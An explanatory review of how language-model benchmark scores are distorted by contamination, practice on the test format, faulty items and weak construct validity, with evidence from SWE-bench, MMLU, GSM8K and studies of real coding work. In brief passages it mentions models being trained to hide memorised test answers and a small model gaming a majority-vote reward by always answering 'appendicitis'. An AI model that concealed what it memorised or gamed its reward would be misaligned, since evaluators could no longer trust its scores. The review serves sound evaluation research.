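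Test items can reach training data in several ways. Developers may collect a published test set when they gather text from the web, or collect the public material its makers used. A company may also store the questions that testers send to its model and train a later model on them. Outsiders can rarely check whether any of this has happened. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues examined the main models of 30 developers as of September 2024 and found useful information about overlap between training and test data for only nine. Four of these had open training data, and the developers of the other five had published an analysis or a description of how they filtered their data.

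Researchers without access to the training data can still test whether a model has memorised a benchmark. They can prompt it with the benchmark's name and the first half of an item to see whether it produces the second half, or check whether it assigns the items a higher probability in their published order than in a shuffled one. These methods can miss items that occurred only a few times in training, and a developer can defeat them by training a model not to reveal what it has memorised, so finding signs of memorisation is more informative than finding none.

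Keeping a test secret avoids much of this exposure, but then everyone has to trust the organisation that holds it. Adding new questions regularly is expensive and makes scores from different years hard to compare. BIG-bench introduced a third approach, putting a unique string in every test file so that developers can filter the files out of training data. This works only if developers look for the string and nobody has copied the questions without it.

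### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each a real fault in one of 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after software engineers checked 1,699 tasks from an earlier benchmark and removed those with obvious problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and urged other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting the score.

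Its engineers audited 138 tasks that an older model, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, mostly in the hidden tests used to judge repairs. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required the repair to be written in a particular way. For example, the tests for one task import a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that wasn't in the description. For example, one task describes a single fault in a mathematics program, but its tests cover three.

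The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because o3 had trouble with them. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass any of these by skill alone, the highest score achievable by skill would be about 84%, just above the 80.9% that models had already reached. The true maximum may be a little higher, since OpenAI described some of the faulty tasks as extremely difficult rather than impossible.

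OpenAI first noticed contamination when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One task, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description did not clearly specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that a version of Django had introduced this parameter.

To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out memorized material. Each model could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID number. Because GPT-5 had the right answers and could have revealed them, OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for hints from GPT-5.

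This is convincing evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks. It doesn't show how many points they gained, because OpenAI didn't report how many tasks each model remembered or how this affected its score. The two defects make each other worse. When a test requires a name that the description leaves out, a model that remembers the original fix can pass while a better programmer may fail. As scores approach the ceiling, a growing share of any further gain has to come from such tasks.

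Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "flawed", though Epoch had earlier estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks had errors. To guard against exposure during the test, Epoch blocks network access and deletes the part of each project's history that follows the fault, so that an agent can't look up how a person repaired it.

Until it had better tests, OpenAI recommended using another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. When it probed for contamination there, it found some too, but much less, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

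### Practising the kind of task

Developers can raise a score a great deal without any leak of test items. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues noticed that from late 2023, technical reports on new models began to mention practices that bring training closer to the tests. Qwen's developers included example instructions and responses in the pretraining data, and StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their data to look more like question answering. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their training data mixtures partly by comparing how well different mixtures did on benchmarks, which can also bring training closer to the tests even if nobody sets out to collect test-like questions.

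Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues are concerned that some models have been trained on test tasks more than others, though they do not regard such training as cheating. To measure its effects, they tested 56 base models (models without separate instruction tuning), with 70 million to 70 billion weights, on MMLU and GSM8K. They divided the models into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after.

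Newer models often train on more data, so a fair comparison has to take account of computation. The usual estimate of the number of arithmetic operations in pretraining is

*C* ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens.

By this estimate, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens used about 7 × 10²³ operations, and Llama 2 with 70 billion weights and 2 trillion tokens used about 8 × 10²³. The researchers then fitted this equation to the scores:

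*A* = α max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ*N* + *r* + ε.

*A* is a model's accuracy and *r* is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 25% on MMLU. Up to a certain amount of computation, whose logarithm is *c*, models do no better than guessing. Above that amount, accuracy rises in a straight line with slope α. *N* is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same computation. The last term, ε, is noise.

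The lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Both leads were statistically significant after the researchers accounted for similarities between models from the same family. The equation explained more than 90% of the variation in scores.

They then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same practice questions, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Older models improved greatly, some of them from chance level to well above it, while newer models gained little. The newer models' remaining lead was small and not statistically significant. Moving the date that separated older from newer models by a few months made no important difference.

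This pattern would be expected if newer models had already had the practice, but it does not prove that practice caused the original lead. To see whether practice could produce such a lead, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of each older model on the task data and compared the copies with the originals. The copies led by about as much as newer models had led older ones, or slightly more. When the researchers then fine-tuned both groups, the difference disappeared again.

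Giving every model the same practice also changed the rankings. On GSM8K, the 56 models moved 7.7 places on average and at most 21. On MMLU, they moved 4.8 places on average and at most 16. The Qwen 1.5 family had looked clearly better than Llama 2 and Pythia at every level of computation, but after the adjustment all three followed nearly the same trend. By one measure, the apparent improvement since November 2023 in the best score for a given amount of computation shrank to a sixth of its original size.

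Practice on test questions can also change whether an ability seems to appear suddenly as models grow. Older models began to beat guessing on MMLU at around 10²² training operations. After training on 64,000 practice questions, they began to beat guessing at about 6 × 10²⁰, roughly one-sixteenth as much computation. A straight line in the logarithm of computation then explained 95% of the variation in scores, up from 63%. Someone who tested only unpractised models could conclude that an ability appears at a certain size, when the small models had mostly lacked familiarity with the test.

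### The same questions in two formats

Leaked test items could also explain newer models' lead on MMLU. To tell the two explanations apart, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues kept the questions the same and changed their format.

ARC and HellaSwag normally use cloze scoring, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to the text of each answer, without listing the options in the prompt. Newer and older models did about equally well on both tests in this format. When researchers rewrote the items in the style of MMLU, with lettered options in the prompt, newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU. Memorised answers should have helped the newer models under cloze scoring too, so their lead must have come mostly from skill at choosing among lettered options. The lead vanished after every model was trained on multiple-choice questions.

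In the reverse experiment, which used cloze scoring on MMLU, the newer models' lead was small and not statistically significant. MMLU's standard format therefore measures both knowledge of the subject and the ability to answer with a letter, and most of the newer models' advantage was in answering with a letter.

For MMLU, this is strong evidence that practice mattered more than leaks. GSM8K differs because it has no lettered options to get used to, and training on six hundred thousand worked problems can teach a model arithmetic as well as how to lay out an answer. If newer models lead because they have done more mathematics, they really are better at school mathematics, and a user who needs it done should prefer them. Giving the models equal practice shows that older ones could have reached the same level with a modest amount of extra training. That weakens the idea that newer models made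 better use of their computation.

The main experiments, on MMLU and GSM8K, cover models released up to 2024 and with up to 70 billion parameters. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found similar results on five harder benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, and with 36 instruction-tuned models.

### Rankings after equal preparation

Zhang and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, turned the adjustment into a general procedure called train-before-test, which gives every model the same fine-tuning before testing. Across 61 models, this raised the average agreement between benchmark rankings (Kendall's τ) from 0.52 to 0.76. The most conspicuous change was in the open version of Natural Questions, whose average agreement with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. Rankings also came to agree nearly as well between fields as within them, so a ranking on science questions predicted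 a ranking on medical questions almost as well as another medical test would.

Fine-tuning itself might have created this agreement, perhaps because some models respond better to it than others. To test this, Zhang and colleagues measured each model's perplexity, or how well it predicted text, on Wikipedia articles, posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and scientific papers. All the texts were from 2025 and therefore newer than any of the models. They then compared the resulting ranking of the models with their ranking on the benchmarks.

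| Perplexity measured | Benchmarks scored | Models | Average τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | Before fine-tuning | All | 0.48 |
| After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | All | 0.74 |
| Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Base | 0.78 |
| Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Instruction-tuned | 0.51 |

The result for base models answers the sceptic best. Their perplexity comes from before any fine-tuning, yet it puts about 89% of model pairs in the same order as the benchmark scores after fine-tuning. The common ranking must therefore reflect something that the models already had. (The comparison leaves out four Gemma models because the software measured their perplexity unreliably.)

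The link is much weaker for instruction-tuned models, because instruction tuning usually raises benchmark scores but makes a model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

Equal preparation also made a single factor explain more of the variation in scores between models. The first principal component accounted for 70% of that variation before fine-tuning and 86% after, and among the Qwen models alone its share rose from 74% to 93%. The component rises with pretraining computation, so Zhang and colleagues suggest that much of what had looked like specialisation came from unequal practice.

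However, their sample makes a strong common factor likely. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion weights, and over such a range the large ones will beat the small ones at nearly everything. Leading models of similar size could still differ along several dimensions after equal practice. The choice of benchmarks may also have strengthened the common factor, since the researchers excluded six on which fine-tuning behaved oddly, for example by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models.

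### Cost, missing training sets and models as released

The most obvious objection to train-before-test is the extra computing time. In one comparison, testing a small Qwen model on GSM8K took 19 minutes, and fine-tuning it first took another 10 hours, so the whole evaluation took about 32 times as long. Zhang and colleagues reply that evaluators would need fewer benchmarks, because each ranking would be a good guide to the others. That is a reasonable answer for someone who wants a general ranking, but it does not help someone who needs to know how accurate a model is at a particular job.

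Lack of training data is a bigger obstacle. Most tests since MMLU have no training set, so an evaluator who wants to fine-tune has to find a substitute. Zhang and colleagues recommend that makers of new benchmarks supply training data again. They also criticize companies that don't let customers fine-tune their models. The criticism may be fair, but evaluators still can't fine-tune those models, and many of the strongest models are commercial.

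A more basic objection is that most people use a model as its developer released it, so a test that first gives weaker models the same practice measures versions nobody can buy. Zhang and colleagues seem to have moved towards this view. Their 2025 preprint recommended making train-before-test a default part of benchmarking, but the version published in 2026 presents it as a complement to direct testing, for judging a model's potential.

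Equal fine-tuning is most useful to buyers who plan to adapt a model, developers deciding which saved version to train further, and researchers claiming that one way of pretraining is better than another. For these comparisons, differences in the models' earlier training on the test task are a distraction.

Contamination can affect scores whether or not a model is fine-tuned before the test, because a model that has memorised the answers still has them after fine-tuning. Evaluators therefore also need test items that no model has been trained on.

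### Adapting a model with one labelled example

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, March 2026) addresses the lack of training data. It first shows that the choice of substitute data can distort the result. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one Qwen mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets in turn, and its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, varied by more than 16 points.

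Their alternative uses reinforcement learning and needs only one labelled example. In the first stage, the model attempts that example repeatedly, and training rewards correct answers, which teaches it the expected form. In the second stage, it trains on the test questions without seeing their answers. It responds to each question 32 times, and training rewards the responses that agree with the most common answer. If 20 of the 32 responses give 408 as the answer, training rewards those 20, whether or not 408 is correct.

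Adapting models on the test questions before scoring them raised the correlation between model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA from 0.58 to 0.91. For the small Qwen model on GSM8K, the whole evaluation required 6.6 times as much computation as direct testing, compared with 32 times for ordinary fine-tuning. Because adapting models on the test questions could amount to contamination, Wang and Heckel adapted models on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were almost the same.

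They then looked at mathematics models that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. According to the published figures, variants of a Qwen model with 7 billion weights beat the original by 27 points on average. After adaptation, the gap almost disappeared. In a more extreme case, a Llama-based model scored 0.6% on MATH500 and its reasoning variant scored 50.0%. After adaptation, they scored 40.5% and 46.3%. The Llama-based model could probably solve some of the problems from the start, since it needed so little help to reach 40%.

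Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. That may be too strong, because the second stage runs for hundreds of training steps and can make a model more reliable as well as more familiar with the format. It can only strengthen answers that the model already gives fairly often, though. Some gains also remained, as models that had learned from the worked solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, kept a consistent lead.

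The method had similar effects in medicine, where labelled data is expensive because doctors have to write it. On a test of diagnosis from patients' records, it raised the accuracy of Google's MedGemma from 69.4% to 86%. Two Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion weights did about as well as doctors. At least one smaller model needed the labelled example. Without it, the model learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its responses, because consistent answers were enough to earn the reward.

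Majority voting suits questions with short answers. It does not work for programming, because two correct programs rarely match, and Wang and Heckel have not tried it on multi-step agents. The coding and agent tests that developers report most in 2026 therefore have no version of this adjustment.

### When preparing for a test pays

A developer who knows that rivals are practising has a reason to practise too. In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt analyse this as a game. Each developer *i* has a model of fixed quality θᵢ and decides how much effort *e*ᵢ to spend on training for the benchmark. The organiser first announces an amount of tuning Δ that every model will receive. A model's score *v* depends on its quality and its total preparation, and its developer's payoff is

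*U*ᵢ = *R*(rank of *v*(θᵢ, *e*ᵢ + Δ)) − *c*(*e*ᵢ),

where *R* is the value of a place on the leaderboard and *c* is the cost of the effort. An ordinary benchmark has Δ = 0. The game has an equilibrium if there is a set of efforts that no developer would want to change alone.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that first place is worth 10 and second place 4, and that model A is slightly better than model B. If neither developer prepares, B's developer can spend 2 to take first place and gain 6, which gives A's developer a reason to prepare as well. Once A is so far ahead that catching up is not worthwhile, B's developer stops spending. A's developer can then stop too, but that gives B's developer the same opportunity again, so no pair of spending levels is stable. If the organiser tunes both models so thoroughly that B's developer would have to spend 9 to overtake A, more than the 6 it would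 gain, neither developer has a reason to prepare.

The general condition is that, for every place *r* below the first,

*c*(*e*ᵣ) ≥ *R*ᵣ₋₁ − *R*ᵣ,

where *e*ᵣ is the effort that the model in place *r* would need to pass the one above it. When this holds, the only equilibrium is one in which nobody prepares and the models rank by quality. When it fails for even one place, there is no equilibrium. The abstract puts this more strongly, saying that current benchmarks lead to games without an equilibrium. What the theorem establishes is that this happens wherever moving up a place is worth more than it costs.

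That is most likely where scores are close together, as they are on saturated tests and on new tests that are very hard for every model. It also depends on how rewards are distributed. If only the top model gets attention, the pressure is concentrated on first place. Developers have less to gain from overtaking each other when rewards fall gradually with rank.

Chen, Zhang and Hardt used Qwen2.5 models of different sizes to estimate how much extra training one model would need to overtake another on the pronoun test WinoGrande. Without any tuning, 18 extra training steps of eight examples each would have been enough to change the ranking. After every model had been tuned for 3,000 steps, it would have taken 384,668. The larger figure is best treated as a rough indication of scale, because it comes from extending fitted curves far beyond ordinary amounts of training. The increase is believable,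 because each further round of tuning helps less than the one before.

The conclusion also depends on the strong assumptions that a model's quality is a single number, that developers know the quality of each other's models, that a better model's advantage in training effort does not shrink as target scores rise, and that nobody trains on the test items. The organiser also has to be able to tune every entry, which rules out many commercial models.

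Gordienko and colleagues, by contrast, held the test procedure fixed and compared ways of combining scores. A leaderboard could use both ideas by tuning every model first and then ranking them with a rule that is hard to rig.

Even with equal tuning, leaderboards would still influence what developers work on. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) examines leaderboards based on people's preferences and finds that judging competitors by a common benchmark can steer their investments towards the same capabilities. A leaderboard could therefore rank models correctly and still make them more alike, leaving users with fewer models that are unusually good at something the benchmark doesn't reward.

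## What a score says about an ability and about real work

Using new questions and giving every model the same practice can reduce the effects of leaked answers and uneven training. But a score of 90% on a clean mathematics test still measures only how well a model answers questions like those on the test. People who quote the score usually want to claim that the model is good at mathematical reasoning or would be useful to an accountant, and each claim needs further evidence.

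### Construct validity, with GSM8K as an example

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed tests for things they could not observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) applies it to benchmarks by separating the ability, the task that stands for it, the metric that scores the task, and the claim people make about the result. For GSM8K, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to school word problems, and the metric is exact match.

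Psychologists distinguish several kinds of evidence for construct validity:

| Kind of validity | Question about GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Content | Do the problems cover all the important parts of mathematical reasoning? |
| Convergent | Do models that do well on it also do well on other tests of mathematical reasoning? |
| Discriminant | Are its scores less closely related to scores on tests of other abilities? |
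| Predictive | Do its scores forecast how models do on new problems, or in work that needs mathematics? |
| Ecological | Do the problems resemble the situations in which people need mathematical reasoning? |

GSM8K's makers described its problems as grade-school mathematics that needs only basic arithmetic, so a high score is not evidence that a model can write a proof. The problems also test reading and arithmetic. A model that reasons well can still fail by misreading the story or multiplying incorrectly. To reduce arithmetic mistakes, GSM8K's makers gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues suggest changing the benchmark itself, so that the model answers with an expression such as (17 × 24) − 9 and the scoring program calculates the result.

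The convergent evidence is good, since GSM8K scores correlated very closely with MATH scores across the HELM models. The discriminant evidence is mixed. GSM8K scores correlated only moderately with HellaSwag scores, but they correlated almost as closely with TruthfulQA scores as with MATH scores. Two outlying models may explain the TruthfulQA correlation.

The leading models kept their scores on newly written problems similar to those in GSM8K, so the benchmark predicts performance on such problems well. It predicts performance on harder material less well. It is probably weakest in ecological validity, which is how well its results carry over to real work. A word problem supplies every number the solver needs and has one right answer, whereas someone planning a budget has to find out which figures matter and where to get them.

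Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but ask for more clarity when people treat it as a test of logical reasoning. The distinction is fair, because the same score can be good evidence for a narrow claim and poor evidence for a broad one.

### Can a finite test stand for a general ability?

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and four colleagues argued that no dataset can measure an ability as broad as general language understanding. The title comes from a children's book in which Sesame Street's Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. He walks through oddly chosen rooms, such as one for carrots, then opens a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside. Raji and colleagues think a benchmark can't contain everything either, even with more tests added, because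 every dataset is finite and comes from a particular context.

They also object to how researchers choose the tasks in a benchmark. If GLUE and SuperGLUE were real tests of language understanding, their tasks should follow from a theory of what understanding involves. The benchmarks' creators instead started with tasks that colleagues found interesting and filtered them by practical criteria such as licensing and file format. The resulting suites barely test pragmatics, which is what people mean beyond the literal sense of their words. The suites also mix knowledge of English with knowledge of the world, which has no clear limits.

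ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs, was supposed to cover the whole world of objects, but 45% of its images came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. An average over such tests also hides whether each score is good enough for practical use. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff's point that 80% accuracy may be enough for classifying irises but not for deciding which mushrooms to eat.

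A limited sample can still support a useful estimate. Pollsters, for example, estimate the views of millions of people from a thousand interviews. Bean and colleagues similarly treat benchmark items as a sample from a much larger set of possible items. If a benchmark's makers define that set and draw from it at random, they can use ordinary statistics to estimate how far the score is likely to be from the true average.

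The reply works only for the set that the makers could draw from. Suppose that a claim covers a range of tasks and that a share *w* of them had no chance of being in the test. If a model's accuracy is *p* on the part that the test covers and *q* on the rest, its accuracy over the whole range is

(1 − *w*)*p* + *wq*.

With *p* = 0.9 and *w* = 0.3, the result could be anything from 0.63 to 0.93, depending on *q*. Testing the model on a million more items would make the estimate of *p* more precise but provide no direct information about *q*. Correlations between tests provide some indirect information, since models that do well on one kind of task usually do well on others. But using them assumes that new models follow the pattern of earlier ones, an assumption that estimating *p* from a random sample doesn't require.

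So Raji and colleagues are right about general language understanding, because nobody can list what it includes, so *w* is unknown. Their argument is much weaker against a test of school arithmetic, whose makers can describe the full range of problems and sample from it. They would probably accept this, as they recommend that benchmarks test concrete, well-defined tasks. For broader questions, they suggest other methods, such as studying a system's errors or removing parts of it to see what each contributes.

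### How benchmark makers support their claims

To find out how often benchmark makers do this work, Bean and colleagues searched the proceedings of six leading conferences from 2018 to 2024. Using keywords, a language model and then human judgement, they narrowed 46,114 papers down to 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. A team of 29 experts reviewed these papers using the same list of questions.

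Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were of contested concepts, such as a model's "harmlessness", so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Many of the abilities also had several parts. Acting as an agent, for example, requires a model to recognise what the user wants and to produce output in the right format, and a single score cannot show which part went wrong.

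The tasks were often far from real use. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a database query that answers someone's question, while 40.7% used at least some artificial ones. Only 17.1% used any random sampling, and 12.3% took all their items from readily available data. Relying on available data can limit a test in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an exam that students take without a calculator. Its problems therefore use numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score would not predict how well the model handles large numbers.

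Of the papers, 53.4% gave some evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 35.2% compared it with other benchmarks for similar abilities. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and this lack of statistical analysis is the easiest of these weaknesses to fix.

These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper, including many of the agent tests that developers now report. Still, disagreement between reviewers could not plausibly turn 16% into a majority.

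### Wrong answers in the answer key

Even a well-defined test with well-chosen topics gives misleading scores if its items are faulty. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, looking up the original source where they could. They called the resulting set of 5,700 questions MMLU-Redux.

They sorted the faults into five types:

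- The question is unclear or lacks information. One econometrics question refers to "equation 16", which does not appear anywhere in it.
- The options are unclear. In college chemistry, part of a long question sometimes ended up as option A, and the real option D disappeared.
- None of the options is correct.
- More than one option is correct.
- The answer key marks the wrong option.

More than 9% of the checked questions had a fault. Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions do, after adjusting for the different sizes of its subjects. Virology was by far the worst subject. 57% of its questions had faults, and about a third had the wrong answer in the key. For example, the answer marked correct for a question about preventing Ebola outbreaks was to send the American army to West Africa.

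An error rate of 6.49% in the test's questions mattered little when GPT-3 scored 44%. By 2024, the best models scored close to 90%, and faulty questions could account for more than half of the points they missed. At that level, a lead of 1 or 2 points may only show that one model matches the answer key's mistakes more often.

Gema and colleagues also report that removing faulty questions changes how models rank. On virology, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights rose from 16th place to joint first. This overstates the change, because the first ranking included dozens of models and the second only ten. Among those ten, Llama started in eighth place. The second ranking also uses only about 43 sound questions, so a single question separates first place (93%) from fifth (91%). The faulty questions clearly lowered the scores, since all ten models scored between 55% and 60% on the original questions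 and between 86% and 93% on the sound ones, but the evidence that they misranked the models is much weaker.

In MMLU's professional law and formal logic subjects, models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models may have memorised the answers. Another possible explanation, at least in law, is that many of the faults are mild. Some questions lack a statement that they concern American law, but a model that assumes they do can still find the expected answer.

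OpenAI traces the overly strict tests in coding benchmarks to a different cause. Programmers on the original projects wrote descriptions and tests for each other and could clear up misunderstandings in conversation. It adds that better models have made such flaws easier to find, so there is less excuse for leaving them in.

### Forecasting success from what an item demands

An average score is a poor basis for predicting whether a model will get a particular question right. If all we know is that a model scores 79.8% on AIME, our best estimate of its chance of solving any AIME problem is 79.8%, whether the problem is easy or hard. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes questions and models on the same scales to better predict success on individual questions. Ruan and colleagues, and later Kearns, had instead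 predicted a model's total score on a task.

Each of the 18 scales runs from 0 (no such demand) to 5 or more. Eleven concern abilities such as logical reasoning or understanding other people's beliefs, and five concern fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual an item is and how long it would take a competent person to answer. For example, an item asking where Sally will look for a marble that someone has moved might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A separate number measures how hard the answer is to guess.

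Zhou and colleagues wrote a detailed guide for each scale and had GPT-4o rate 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of items, its ratings correlated at 0.86 on average with ratings that five people had agreed on.

To measure a model's ability on one scale, they take the items whose demand on that scale is at least as high as on any other, and plot the model's success rate against that demand. They then fit an S-shaped curve, and the model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science, and its accuracy on the items they used was 62%. If a tester added many copies of the hardest items, its accuracy would fall below 40%, but the curve and the ability would stay the same. The estimate also uses only one model's results, so it doesn't change when other models are added to the comparison,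 as values on the Epoch index can.

The ratings showed that many benchmarks do not measure what their names suggest. A set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also required considerable ability on most of the other scales. Several tests of reasoning about time contained only easy items. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research, reports that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" benchmark and below 15% on another because the items differ greatly in what they require.

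For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a small statistical program to estimate the probability that the model will succeed on an item, given the item's 19 numbers. They measured the programs' performance with AUROC, the chance that a program gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

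The program's average AUROC was 0.84 on new items from familiar tasks, the same as for a language model fine-tuned to make the predictions with far more computation. It fell to 0.81 on tasks left out of the program's training data, where the fine-tuned model scored 0.79, and to 0.75 on new benchmarks, where the fine-tuned model did much worse. The program's probabilities were also well calibrated, differing from the actual success rates on new benchmarks by about 4 percentage points on average.

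Microsoft's summary gives a more impressive figure, about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o perform on new tasks. This probably comes from GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88, which was measured on familiar tasks and is not a share of correct predictions. OpenAI's o1 answered 84% of the items correctly, so someone who always predicted success for o1 would be right 84% of the time but would have an AUROC of only 0.5.

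The drop to 0.75 matters most for someone who wants to know how a model will do on unfamiliar work. It was largest for reasoning models such as o1, partly because the collection had too few items that were hard enough for them. Today's models are much stronger, so the collection would need many harder items to be useful now. The method was also tested only on items with known answers. The results support using demand ratings to predict performance from one benchmark to another, but they don't establish whether the ratings predict success at work.

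### From a base model's score to the finished model

When developers choose a pretrained model to develop further, they often use its score on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU to predict how well it will eventually perform. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (Li, Ma and colleagues, May 2026) compared these scores with results on HealthBench, which grades open-ended medical advice against criteria written for each question. The pretrained models' multiple-choice scores correlated only weakly with the same models' HealthBench scores after instruction tuning.

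Li and colleagues propose a different test for the pretrained model. For each question, a language model writes one answer that meets all the criteria, then another of about the same length that fails one to five of them. Another model checks both answers. The pretrained model then has to pick the better one. It can do this by comparing probabilities, even if it cannot yet write a good answer itself. Its accuracy correlated at more than 0.9 with the finished model's results across medicine, law and finance, creative writing and complicated instructions.

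Such a high correlation is less surprising than it seems, because the new test uses the same questions and criteria as the benchmarks it predicts. A multiple-choice test on academic subjects lacks this advantage. Li and colleagues also tried a more practical check by applying reinforcement learning to two Qwen models. The model with 4 billion weights had ranked higher on their test than an older one with 7 billion, and it also did better after the reinforcement learning. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one pair of models.

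Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt found that a base model's perplexity predicted fairly well how it would rank after fine-tuning. The correlation here is weaker, probably because their benchmarks were mostly multiple-choice tests, while giving medical advice also depends on things like noticing missing information and adding the right warnings.

### Benchmark gains and finished work

Software development offers the best evidence on whether scores predict results at work, because programmers leave public records. To change a shared project, they submit a pull request, and someone decides whether to merge it into the project's code.

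METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 changes that AI models had written for the benchmark's tasks. Of these changes, 265 had passed the automated tests. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. They approved only 68% of these, so METR divided every model's approval rate by 0.68 to allow for strict or inconsistent reviewing.

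Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than by the automated tests. Some rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other code or did not fix the problem. METR cautions that the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a change after review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may have changed since. The study is good evidence that a model scoring 60% cannot necessarily finish 60% of such jobs unaided, but it does not show that higher-scoring models are no better than lower-scoring ones.

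*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) examined that comparison using a natural experiment. On 12 June 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5 was released, a US export control directive cut off all access to it for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 80.0% for Fable 5. If benchmark scores predict finished work, these users should have finished less during the suspension.

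Hua followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 and compared them with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. The analysis fits this equation to their pull requests:

*Y*ᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + β₀*P*₀ + β₁*P*₁ + β₃*P*₃ + ε.

*Y*ᵢₜ is 1 if developer *i*'s pull request from day *t* was merged into the project within seven days, and 0 otherwise. αᵢ captures how often that developer's requests usually succeed, and γₜ captures anything that affected everyone on that day. The three *P* terms mark requests by Fable users before the release, during the first days of access and after access returned, so each β compares one of these periods with the suspension. The effect of having Fable 5 is the average of β₁ and β₃.

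That effect was 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3. Hua also studied developers who switched to newer Claude models at five ordinary upgrades. Their merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). Where both models had SWE-Bench Pro scores, the newer one scored 5 to 18 points higher. Developers who switched had 2.4% more requests merged per week than those who did not, but the interval ran from −4.9% to +10.2%.

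The merge rate had little room to improve because developers already got about 95% of their requests merged before the upgrades. In a sample Hua examined, developers had merged 95% of their own requests, usually without anyone else's approval. A merge therefore shows that a developer considered the work finished, which is a much lower standard than METR's maintainers applied. The suspension is also weaker evidence than it first appears, because only 27% of the former Fable users' requests named Fable 5 after access returned. For requests that used it, the estimated effect was 2.7 points, and the interval reached 8.0, which is about as much as the rate could have risen.

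Hua thinks the most likely explanation is that developers mostly give models jobs that the older model can already do. If so, the benchmark gains may be real but on problems that people rarely give to models. This would fit the finding that almost everything was merged both before and after the upgrades.

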